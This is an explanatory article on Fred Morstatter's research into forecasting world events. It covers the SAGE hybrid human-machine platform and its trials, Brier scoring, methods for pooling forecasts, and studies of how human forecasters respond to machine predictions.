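# Fred Morstatter on human–AI hybrid forecasting and language models as forecasters

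## Morstatter's work and how forecasts are scored

Fred Morstatter is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how to forecast world events and how people behave online. Much of his forecasting research is on hybrid forecasting, which combines human judgment with machine models. He helped build SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a web platform on which non-experts forecast elections, conflicts, oil prices and disease outbreaks with the help of statistical predictions. More recently, he has co-written studies of language models as forecasters in their own right. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate text.

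Morstatter grew up in Akron, Ohio, and took his doctorate at Arizona State University. He joined USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in July 2017. In an interview for USC Viterbi's *ISI Spotlight* (2019), he said he had first wanted a university faculty post, but that ISI could run much larger projects than a traditional academic institution. His ISI staff profile, *Fred Morstatter*, lists his current posts as research associate professor of computer science and research team lead. Aram Galstyan, then director of ISI's artificial intelligence division, led the SAGE project. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues introduced the system in *SAGE* (2019), and Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues reported its main trial in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023). The papers have 23 and 29 authors respectively, so the results are the team's, and individual ideas can rarely be attributed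 to one person.

Forecasting is only part of Morstatter's work. His USC Information Sciences Institute homepage lists many papers on whether the data Twitter gave researchers represented Twitter as a whole, starting with a 2013 comparison of the company's limited public stream and its full one. A 2018 paper covers tampering with Twitter's sample. Other papers cover misinformation, bias and fairness in machine learning, and, in 2023, demographic bias in the job recommendations of ChatGPT and LLaMA. According to the summary of a talk he gave for CINA, a research center at George Mason University, Morstatter said that accounts that push misinformation build redundancies into their efforts, which allow software to find them, and that how polarized the targets are plays an important part in how susceptible they are. The podcast summary by Moothedath (2024), *We answer questions that companies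 are not brave enough to answer*, reports his view that explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can trace to reasons, could calm some of the worry about bias and misuse. The institute also describes his work modeling what people in different cultures value and how they express emotion, and forecasting insurgencies in Mozambique.

### Forecasting questions and crowds

In this field, a forecasting question is about a future event and has fixed answer options, a closing date and a stated source that settles it. The options must not overlap and must cover every possible outcome. A forecaster gives each option a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues give two examples from SAGE. One was about the closing price of Japan's Nikkei 225 stock index on 11 January 2019, with three options: below 20,550, from 20,550 to 21,750, or above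 21,750. The other was a yes-or-no question about whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019.

The stated source matters because, without clear rules for checking the answer, two people could disagree about who was right even after the event. For a question about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019, the organizers specified the database of a famine-warning network, the market and product to look up, and the hours of the week in which they would check it. Such rules also limit what the organizers can ask, since many things a government would like to know do not fit into a handful of options with a date attached.

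One reason to collect forecasts from many people instead of asking one expert is that experts have a poor record. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' predictions over time and found accuracy comparable to random guessing. The other reason is that averaging can reduce error. Each person's estimate mixes some real information with some error. For example, one forecaster may read too much into a news story that another has missed. When such errors are independent, some push the estimate up and others push it down, so they largely cancel in an average. Shared errors do not cancel, so if everyone relies on the same wrong report, adding more forecasters does not help. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues warn for a related reason that social influence can harm a pool of opinions, and they note that pooling works best when the organizers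 can track each person's accuracy over time.

The US government had already tested this idea at scale in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a program launched in 2010 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, five research teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with the plain average of a benchmark group's forecasts. One team, the Good Judgment Project under Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, came out far ahead. The case study puts its gain over the benchmark at about 70%. IARPA's program manager Seth Goldstein put it at over 50% in *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), his slides for prospective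 bidders.

Those slides were for the successor program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), which funded and tested SAGE. IARPA wanted HFC to produce substantially more accurate forecasts than the best ACE methods and to handle many more questions. Goldstein planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to use human attention sparingly and leave suitable work to machines. The plan ruled out crowd methods that used no machine data, and also machine models with no human forecasters, on the ground that an analyst would always be involved in the intelligence agencies.

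When IARPA launched the program in August 2017, Goldstein said a combination could be more accurate than either method alone and cover more questions, according to *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* in Intelligence Community News. The agency gave contracts to three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and USC. The research ended in May 2020. IARPA's own summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, credits the program with a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline.

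### The Brier score

A claim such as "10% more accurate" needs a measure of accuracy. The right measure for probabilities is not obvious, because a forecast of 70% for "yes" is neither simply right nor simply wrong, whatever happens. The HFC used the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950).

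The score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. The option that came true counts as 1 and every other option as 0. For each option, one subtracts this value from the stated probability and squares the difference. The sum of the squares is the score for that question, and lower is better. Take a forecast of 70% "yes" and 30% "no". If the event happens, the score is

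(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

If it does not happen, the score is

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

A forecast of 50% on each of two options always scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The best possible score is 0, and the worst is 2, for a forecast that gives 100% to the wrong option.

| Stated probability of "yes" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
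| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Squaring the errors makes the penalty for a confident mistake much larger than the reward for a confident success. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% improves the score by 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.64 if it does not, so forecasters should expect to benefit from the move only if they believe the chance is above 80%.

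Brier worried that, under many scoring systems, weather forecasters could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting their honest opinions. This does not work under the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Forecasting 100% gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and forecasting 50% gives 0.5. No other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature "proper".

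Some reference points help in reading the scores. A person who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over C options scores (C − 1)/C, which is 0.5 for two options, about 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than ignorance on a yes-or-no question but respectable on a question with five answers. Goldstein gave the score of the ACE crowd as about 0.15, which corresponds roughly to putting 72% on events that happened and 28% on events that did not. (Some studies count only the "yes" option. That halves every two-option score, so numbers from different studies are not always on the same scale.)

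A more demanding reference point is the base rate, which is how often such events happen. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for an average score of 0.42. The actual forecasts averaged 0.19. The improvement came from what the forecaster knew about the particular days, beyond the general frequency of rain.

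Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues describe two ways the HFC's organizers adapted the score. For questions whose options have an order, like the Nikkei price bands, the organizers used a variant that takes the order into account. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average and forecasters could revise at any time, so the organizers scored each forecaster's current forecast every day and averaged over the days, which means that early accuracy affects the score. If the event happens, someone who says 50% for the first half of the time a question is open and 90% for the second half scores 0.26, which is worse than the 0.18 of someone who says 70% throughout.

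The Brier score also quantifies the benefit of pooling forecasts. Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.5, 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.23. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.18. If the event does not happen, the three scores average 1.03 and the pooled forecast scores 0.98. The pooled forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. But it can still score worse than the best member, who in the first case is the one who said 90%. Much of the work on aggregation, which means merging many forecasts into a single probability for each answer, is an attempt to identify the best member in advance.

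### Two early claims

In the ISI interview of April 2019, after SAGE's first year and before the team had published its main results, Morstatter said the system was best at answering questions that were "quantitative in nature", because the machine models could exploit large datasets about those events. He said the next step was to forecast events that had never happened before, or only very rarely, such as whether a certain prisoner would go free from a particular country by a certain date. No dataset covers that, so the team was building models based on other events in the country.

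This fairly modest claim has held up. The next step proved hard. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues later wrote that the models for questions without a suitable data series either covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

The other claim is more striking but much weaker as evidence. In an article for USC's engineering school, *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), Morstatter said that non-experts on SAGE had predicted in April 2019 that North Korea would launch a missile before July. It did so in May. "That was something I don't think any of us thought was going to happen," he said. Dahlgren and Shaikh (2019), in *North Korea Fires Short-Range Ballistic Missile, MLRS*, confirm that the test of 4 May included a short-range ballistic missile. Mesch understates the surprise by calling it the country's first launch in seven months. Fortune (2019) reported a lull of 17 months, and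 the previous ballistic missile test was in November 2017.

The crowd made a good call on a question where recent history pointed the other way, but it is hard to tell how much skill that shows. The article does not give the probability that the crowd assigned, and without it nobody can compute a score. A forecast of 55% would have earned about 0.4, barely better than a 50% forecast, while one of 90% would have earned 0.02. SAGE had also put more than 450 questions to its forecasters by August 2019. Among that many, an organizer could find a few impressive hits for almost any group, including one that guessed.

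Even with a known probability and no selection, one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Imagine two forecasters who each say 70% on every yes-or-no question. The first is well informed, and the events happen 70% of the time, while the second is bluffing, and they happen half the time. When an event happens, both get the same score, 0.18. A single success is only 1.4 times as likely for the informed forecaster as for the bluffer (70% against 50%), so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of either one.

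Over many questions, the informed forecaster's average score settles near 0.42 and the bluffer's near 0.58, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. After ten questions, luck typically shifts each average by about 0.12, enough to hide much of the 0.16 gap between them. After 400 independent questions, luck shifts each average by only about 0.02, so the gap is clear. Real questions are not fully independent, since one crisis can decide several of them, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Both forecasters must also answer the same questions, because a low average may only mean that the questions were easy.

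In the same article, Morstatter made a more reliable kind of claim, that SAGE's forecasters were doing better than a control system with only human forecasters. Mesch reports that the systems were compared on the same set of more than 400 questions.

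## Combining human forecasts with statistical models

SAGE combined hundreds of human forecasts and a few machine forecasts into one probability. Benjamin and colleagues described the procedure and its main test in 2019. SAGE did beat a human-only system, as claimed, by a modest margin, but adding machine forecasts directly to the human ones accounts for very little of that margin.

### From a question to a single probability

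SAGE first looked for data on each question, using a module that Beger and Ward (2018) built and describe in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*. The module compared each question's title with prewritten templates. For example, a question about the price of Brent crude oil on a given day would match a template that pointed to the right price series. Only about a third of the questions in the program's first trial, in 2018, had a usable series, compared with about 45% in 2019.

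Next, SAGE ran time-series models, which project the past values of a series into the future. The program's rules required full automation, and the team sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the question opened. That left no time to build specialized models, so the team used simple ones. A random walk uses the latest value as its forecast, with more uncertainty further into the future. ARIMA, the team's main model, uses the history of a series to estimate how each value depends on the ones just before it. Exponential smoothing averages past values and gives newer ones more weight. A plain average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing performed best of 28 candidates and clearly beat a neural network.

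To answer a forecasting question, the software had to convert such a projection into probabilities. Suppose a model projects an oil price of $60, with a typical error of $4, and the answer options are below $58, $58 to $62, and above $62. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probabilities are about 31%, 38% and 31%, respectively.

SAGE kept only the newest 40% of human forecasts for each question (20 out of 50, for example) and gave the older ones in that group less weight, because a month-old forecast may not reflect recent news. It also gave more weight to people who had good track records, revised often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Signs of skill other than track record matter most at the start, when few questions have closed. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that psychological traits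 help to predict accuracy while track records are short, but that past performance becomes the stronger predictor as results accumulate.

SAGE then recalibrated the forecasts. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so it moved their forecasts toward the middle, but averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence for "yes" and each says 70%, all the evidence together may justify more than 70%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. One common method raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%, and 50% stays the same. A power below 1 has the opposite effect. SAGE's best version made its averages less extreme at the start of the season and slightly more extreme by the end.

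The machine forecast came last. At first the team gave it a fixed share, for example a quarter of the crowd's weight. The best version instead counted a time-series model as eight forecasters of average skill, and the less sophisticated models for other questions as four. With n average forecasters and a time-series model, the result is

(n × human average + 8 × machine forecast) / (n + 8).

Suppose the model gives 80% and people average 60%. With 40 people, the result is (40 × 60 + 8 × 80) / 48, or about 63%. With two people, it is (2 × 60 + 8 × 80) / 10, or 76%. A fixed quarter share would give 64% in both cases. Under the newer rule, the model had little influence on questions with many forecasters and most of the influence on questions with few. It also had more influence when the human forecasts were old or came from people with poor records.

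### The 2019 trial

The main test ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. SAGE had 547 forecasters. A control group of 538 used another platform, run by the program's evaluators, that had no data charts or machine predictions. Both groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. SAGE's forecasters earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts.

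SAGE could enter 40 official versions of its aggregation method. The best scored 0.3065, where lower is better, a 9.8% improvement on the 0.3398 of the best control method and close to the 10% that IARPA reports for the program. Both scores look better than they should because the best versions were picked after the event. For a yes-or-no question, the scores correspond to putting about 61% and 59% on the right answer. Benjamin and colleagues also give the gap as a Cohen's d of 0.126, or about an eighth of the typical spread in scores, which is a small effect by the usual conventions.

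The comparison was also less even than the group sizes suggest, because SAGE's best version used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. It could draw on up to 1,085 people, while the control methods had 538. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season with parts of the system switched on one after another to see where the advantage came from:

| Forecasts used | Aggregation method | Approximate Brier score | Share of the gap explained |
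|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | Best control method | 0.340 | 0% |
| Control group | SAGE's | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE's forecasters | SAGE's | 0.308 | 97% |
| Both groups and machine models | SAGE's | 0.307 | 100% |

The first 31% came from SAGE's method making better use of the control group's forecasts, with no machine forecasts involved. In retrospect, the team found that the method differed by extremizing less, especially early in the season. The next 66% came from adding SAGE's own forecasters. This nearly doubled the number of people, but the new forecasters had also seen charts and, in many cases, machine predictions. The breakdown cannot separate the effect of adding people from the effect of what they had seen. Merging in the machine forecasts at the end supplied the remaining 3%, or about 0.001 points.

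The last figure probably understates the contribution of the machine forecasts. Some of their effect may already be in the forecasts of people who saw them, and the last step in such a breakdown gets credit only for improvement beyond the earlier steps. On the questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, Benjamin and colleagues put the gain from merging in machine forecasts at 2 to 3%. But they report that no single stage's effect was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain any one of them. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the whole SAGE package beat the control package, but weak evidence that machine forecasts were the reason.

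### Why an average can beat both of its parts

There is still good reason in theory to expect machine forecasts to help, even when they are no better than the crowd's, because the two may err on different events. Suppose two events both happen, and one source gives them 90% and 50% while the other gives them 50% and 90%. Each source scores 0.02 on one event and 0.5 on the other, for an average of 0.26. Averaging their forecasts gives 70% for each event, which scores better, at 0.18. If both sources had given 90% to the first event and 50% to the second, averaging would have changed nothing.

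For yes-or-no questions, the score of the averaged forecast equals the average of the two scores minus half the squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example, that is 0.26 − 0.4² / 2 = 0.18. Over many questions, the average therefore beats both sources whenever the mean squared difference between their forecasts is larger than the difference between their mean scores. Averaging two equally good sources always improves the score if they ever disagree, but averaging a strong source with a much weaker one can give a worse score than the strong source alone.

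SAGE's human and statistical forecasts came close to the favorable case for combining. On the 153 questions that all the models covered, the best time-series model did better than a simple average of human forecasts and slightly worse than the best aggregate of forecasts from people who had seen no machine predictions. The model's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with that aggregate's scores, so the two often did badly on different questions.

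In the 2018 trial, machine forecasts scored 0.36 on killings by the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, where volunteers scored 0.65 (lower is better). On a food price index, machine forecasts scored 0.39 and volunteers 0.12. Beger and Ward suggest that machines do better on counts of violent events because people without technical skills struggle to compile them. But the Boko Haram averages cover only two questions and the food price averages only three. Over the whole trial, machine forecasts averaged 0.39, paid workers 0.43 and volunteers 0.32. The machine's lead over the paid workers is largely due to which questions it could answer, since paid workers without charts also averaged 0.39 on those questions.

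The team looked for a way to predict whether human or machine forecasts would do better on a given question, so that it could use the better source instead of averaging them. It searched a large variety of question and data features and found no clear pattern. A statistical classifier could spot bad machine forecasts somewhat better than chance, but only late in the 2019 trial, when it was too late to be useful.

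*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021), which Morstatter co-wrote, compared two daily forecasts of the 2020 US presidential election in 13 battleground states, from April to the eve of the election. One came from *The Economist*'s statistical model, which used polls, economic conditions and similar factors. The other came from PredictIt, a market where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if a given party wins. A contract that costs 70 cents implies a roughly 70% chance that the party will win.

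The market was more accurate early on, especially in April, and the model was more accurate as the election approached. Over the whole period they were almost level, with 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market. A plain average of the two scored 0.1499. These scores count only one of the two options, so they must be doubled to compare them with SAGE's. Averaging helped more on the last day, when the model scored 0.1339, the market 0.1414 and the average 0.1228. The formula above implies that the two forecasts typically differed by about 11 percentage points over the whole period and about 24 on the last day.

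The model and the market made different kinds of mistakes. The model gave the Democrats a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, but they lost both states. The market's probabilities for the Democrats were too low in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which they won fairly comfortably. The average of the two did not beat both sources in any state, but it avoided the worst errors of each.

Sethi and colleagues also propose setting the weights automatically, by adding a trading program to the market that bets as if the model's probabilities were correct. The program makes money and moves prices more if the model is good, and runs out of money if it is bad. In a simulation with $1,000 for each state, the program would have earned about 16%. But it would have lost money if Arizona and Wisconsin, which had a combined margin of about 31,000 votes, had gone the other way. Because the 13 results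 were closely connected, Sethi and colleagues warn against treating the study as a contest between models and markets. The next election supports that caution. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), markets consistently gave Donald Trump a higher chance of winning than poll-based models did from mid-August 2024 onward, and he won. The markets' late forecasts were better this time, although one result proves little.

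Averaging can also fail, as the formula predicts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which combining the best human with the best language model gave worse results than the model alone. However, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) stresses that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a 2025 review of the field, concludes that hybrid systems are often more accurate across many settings and methods, but that researchers still know too little about how to manage the correlation between human and machine forecasts, how far people should trust the machines, and how each can keep learning from the other.

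### Learning the weights from data

A rule such as "eight average forecasters" treats all time-series questions alike, although a person who forecasts interest rates well may forecast elections poorly. In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, Huang, Abeliuk, Morstatter and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to set the weights for each question.

The network represents each forecast as a list of numbers that reflects its probabilities, the person or model that made it, and circumstances such as how many people have answered. It represents the question's text as another list, the "anchor". The better the two lists match, the more weight the forecast gets. The weight is proportional to exp(A·K / √d), where A is the anchor, K is the forecast's list and d is the length of each list, and all the weights add up to 1. The match also depends on the date of the combined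 forecast. The design adapts "attention", a technique from language processing that usually uses the latest item in a sequence to determine what is relevant. That makes sense for words in a sentence, but the latest forecast could come from anyone, so the network uses the question instead.

On 375 SAGE questions with 2,240 human forecasters and three machine models, the method scored 0.251, compared with 0.304 for the best conventional method, which used recency, track records and extremizing. This 17% improvement is larger than SAGE's whole advantage in the 2019 trial, but the test was easier than live forecasting. Huang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other four. They describe no split by date, so the network could apparently learn from questions that closed after the one it was tested on. Some questions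 were also nearly identical, such as those about the closing price of the same item on different days. The conventional methods had the same training questions, but a flexible network can benefit more from such overlap.

In a separate test on questions that had both kinds of forecast, the network scored 0.297 with human forecasts only, 0.318 with machine forecasts only, and 0.290 with both, so adding machine forecasts again helped a little. When the input left out who had made each forecast, the network scored 0.303 with or without machine forecasts.

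In the 2019 trial, the simpler method performed best among those that ran live. Benjamin and colleagues think complex methods mostly lacked training data, because few questions had closed early in the season and new data sources kept arriving. They mention anchor attention as the exception among the complex methods they tested.

### Answering more questions with the same people

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real advantage of a hybrid system is that it can handle more questions without more people. If the same crowd has to answer twice as many questions, each question gets about half as many forecasts, and accuracy should fall. The team simulated this by deleting random forecasters from the 2019 data, and accuracy held up better when the aggregate included machine forecasts. This is plausible given the weighting rule, because a model that counts as eight people has the most influence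 on questions that few people have answered.

The team also tried to make better use of forecasters' time. Software ranked the open questions for each forecaster, based on that person's past choices and results on similar questions, and hid questions that already had plenty of forecasts. After about two months, forecasters who saw these personal rankings began to do consistently better than those who saw a standard list. Their scores were up to 7% lower (lower is better), a statistically significant difference.

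A simulation then tested how many forecasts SAGE could do without:

| Forecasts kept | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| A random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Those left after regularly dropping the worst forecasters | 61.4% | 0.376 |
| The same, with a cap on popular questions | 37.8% | 0.375 |

The last version used 62% fewer forecasts than the full set and was slightly more accurate. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from dropping weak forecasters. The cap then eliminated many more forecasts without reducing accuracy, because another opinion on a settled question changes little. Even randomly removing 38% of the forecasts barely reduced accuracy.

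This result is about managing a crowd of human forecasters. The simulation took plain averages of their forecasts, without SAGE's weights or machine models. SAGE's full method already gave weak forecasters less weight, so dropping them would probably improve it less than it improved the plain averages.

Bad data was the main limit on the machine side. Some official sources, including the OECD and the oil exporters' group OPEC, revise past values when they publish new ones. Technical faults in SAGE's own platform distorted counts of armed conflict. In 2018, a question about Iraq's oil production depended on OPEC's monthly reports, which were PDFs that software could not easily read. The team substituted another source, whose figures fell in the wrong answer range. Such errors were hard to find without rebuilding a data series by hand, and choosing a good enough model was easier than dealing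 with bad data.

The team had also used marginal data to cover as many questions as possible. The resulting forecasts were often either very good or, more commonly, very bad. Looking back, Benjamin and colleagues would have covered fewer questions and spent more time checking the data. This limits their case for scale, because machine forecasts can relieve people only on questions with good data. They call the size of the gain an open hypothesis.

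## Showing machine predictions to human forecasters

SAGE merged machine forecasts with human ones, and it also showed the machine forecasts to many of its forecasters while they were making up their minds. Merging works the same way whatever people think of the model, but the benefit of showing them its forecasts depends on how well they can tell when it is likely to be right. People who follow the model blindly copy its mistakes.

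### The 2019 experiment

In the 2019 trial, the team randomly assigned SAGE's forecasters to one of three versions of the site. In condition B, people saw relevant news articles and, where available, charts of past data. Condition C added the ARIMA model's prediction to the chart. In condition D, people could also switch models, change the range of data a model used, or enter their own average and spread for software to convert into probabilities.

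Condition D was a response to algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advice to identical advice from an algorithm and to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it.

The table gives standardized Brier scores, which adjust for how hard each question was. Zero is average and lower is better. The 25th percentile marks off the best quarter of scores.

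| Condition | What forecasters saw | Forecasters | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | No charts or predictions | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| B | Charts and news | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| C | Charts, news and predictions | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| D | The same, with adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The average forecaster in each of the three SAGE conditions did slightly worse than the control group. But the control group used another platform, so any difference between the two platforms could explain the gap. Comparisons among conditions B, C and D are more reliable because the team randomly assigned people to them. Condition C beat condition B on all three measures, but the difference in means is only about 1% of the typical spread in scores.

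These figures dilute any effect, because fewer than half of the questions had charts and predictions. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw predictions scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for those in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that predictions help skilled forecasters but not average ones. However, "skilled" here seems to refer to the 25th-percentile score, not to people the team had identified beforehand as skilled. Scores also varied more in condition C than in the other conditions. Perhaps predictions made good scores better and bad scores worse, as would happen if some people followed a model that was sometimes very good and sometimes very bad.

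Condition D had the best mean of the three SAGE conditions, but probably not because of its tools. Its forecasters did not do well on the questions with charts, where the tools would have mattered, and they used the tools very rarely. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether control over a model reduces algorithm aversion.

Machine predictions seem to have helped more when people's forecasts were combined. On questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine predictions scored 6% better than those of people who could not. This is at least twice the gain from adding machine forecasts afterward, though it too is not statistically significant on its own.

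### How much weight people gave the machine

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how far people move toward a prediction they see. Morstatter was one of the four authors. The data evidently come from the 2018 trial, since the forecasters were unpaid volunteers, unlike those of 2019, and the example question concerns the South Korean won's exchange rate on 29 June 2018. The paper compares a group that saw only charts with a group that saw charts and an ARIMA prediction.

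The study treats each forecast as a mixture:

forecast = α × own prior + (1 − α) × machine forecast.

The prior is what the person would have said without the machine. An α of 1 means people ignored the machine, and an α of 0 means they copied it. The average α was 0.86, so a person who would have said 60% and sees a machine forecast of 80% moves to about 63% (0.86 × 60 + 0.14 × 80).

Nobody recorded the volunteers' priors, so Abeliuk and colleagues inferred them from the people who saw only charts. For each question and period of at least a week, they used the average and spread of the charts-only forecasts as everyone's prior. They then found the value of α that best fit the forecasts of people who had seen the machine's prediction. If people move toward that prediction, their average should shift toward it and their forecasts should bunch together. For example, if forecasts range from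 40% to 80% and everyone moves 14% of the way toward 80%, the new range is about 46% to 80%.

Forecasts varied less among people who saw the machine predictions, although the paper appears to swap the labels on the figures. It gives the variance, a measure of spread, as 0.073 for people who saw predictions and 0.052 for people who did not, and calls this a decrease. Under the paper's model, the variance among people who saw predictions should be α² times the variance among the others, and so smaller. With the labels reversed, α would be the square root of 0.052 / 0.073, or about 0.84, which is close to the reported 0.86. This helps check the labels but is not independent support for the model, because the team estimated α from the spread of the forecasts.

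Under this formula, if everyone gives the machine forecast a weight of 14%, the average of their forecasts equals what software would get by averaging their priors and mixing in the machine forecast at 14%. Showing people the prediction improves on that mix only if they give the machine more weight when it is more accurate relative to them.

### Who trusted the machine, and when

To find out whether people could do this, Abeliuk and colleagues ranked the volunteers by their accuracy on 126 separate questions that had no charts or machine forecasts, then split them into a more skilled and a less skilled half. They estimated separate priors for each half. The more skilled half gave the machine a baseline weight of about 15%, and the less skilled half about 7%.

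The team measured how helpful the machine was on each question by the share of charts-only forecasters it beat. When helpfulness rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters gave the machine only about 5 percentage points more weight. Less skilled forecasters gave it 1.5 points more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. People also trusted the machine a little more when its past forecasts had scored well.

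One of the two biases the study tested for was anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just seen. Earlier research suggested that anchors have less influence when people are uncertain, so the team expected people to give the machine's predictions less weight on questions where forecasters disagreed widely. If anything, people gave them slightly more. This is only indirect evidence against anchoring, and Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that other effects may have hidden it.

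Confirmation bias means favoring information that supports what you already believe. The study counted a machine forecast as confirming if it was more confident than the group in the answer the group favored, such as 80% "yes" when the group said 60%. People gave such forecasts about 6 points more weight, and the effect was almost twice as large for less skilled forecasters. Calling this a bias may be too harsh, because agreement between separate sources justifies more confidence, which is also the reasoning behind extremizing.

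In the team's simulations, confirmation bias reduced accuracy only slightly, and mostly when the machine's forecasts were poor. If a good model's forecast matches the group's, the group was probably right already. Simulated volunteers who relied more on the machine for all questions became more accurate where it beat most people, but lost more accuracy on the other questions than they gained. Since the volunteers were more accurate than the machine in 2018, their reluctance to follow it was reasonable. Giving a machine forecast little weight is not in itself a sign of algorithm aversion, and the method cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own view.

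The paper's discussion says that people took the machine's advice when the task was difficult, but its statistical results weakly suggest the opposite.

### Did both groups start from the same beliefs?

The estimates of α depend on the assumption that people who saw predictions would otherwise have made the same forecasts as people who saw only charts. Random assignment makes this reasonable for large groups. But Beger and Ward, who analyzed the same season, found a large gap between the two groups of volunteers even on questions where neither group saw anything extra:

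| Volunteers | Brier score, questions without charts | Brier score, questions with charts and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Saw neither charts nor predictions | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Saw charts only | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Saw charts and predictions | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Beger and Ward suggest that charts may have taught people to consider past data on other questions too. However, on questions without charts, occasional forecasters in the charts-only group did as well as very active ones, who had seen many more charts. Chance differences in who was assigned to each group seem at least as likely an explanation, because the groups were small. On one set of ten questions, only 20 charts-only volunteers and 40 who saw predictions made any forecasts.

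Unequal groups could distort α in either direction. Suppose the charts-only group averages 60%, the machine forecast is 80%, and the people who saw it average 63%. The method gives an α of 0.85. But if those people would have averaged 55% without the machine forecast, they moved 8 of the 25 points toward it, and their true α was 0.68. If they would have averaged 63% anyway, they ignored it, and their true α was 1.

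The separate priors for more and less skilled volunteers correct some of this, but a split into two halves is coarse. The figure of 0.86 therefore suggests that people moved a little, but it is not a precise measurement. The finding about skilled forecasters is somewhat safer. If the people who saw predictions were less accurate to begin with, their forecasts would tend to be further from the truth, and so further from good machine forecasts. They would then appear to distrust good models, but the study found the opposite.

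The same problem affects Beger and Ward's own conclusion that seeing a chart slightly helped accuracy in 2018 and seeing a prediction slightly hurt it. Volunteers who saw predictions scored 0.09 worse than the charts-only group on questions with predictions and 0.12 worse on questions without charts, so the predictions may have done no harm. Among the paid workers, who far outnumbered the volunteers in the data, those who saw charts and predictions scored 0.38 and those who saw neither scored 0.39.

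### Training

If people differ in how well they use a model, training might help. In the 2019 trial, the team randomly assigned forecasters either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting that gave no tips. The training used a cartoon story to teach reasoning with probabilities, how each machine model works, and how to avoid trusting a model too much or too little.

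Trained forecasters did better afterward, with a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.56). Benjamin and colleagues checked that the trained group had not been more accurate beforehand. People who saw an animated version did significantly better than those who saw a static one.

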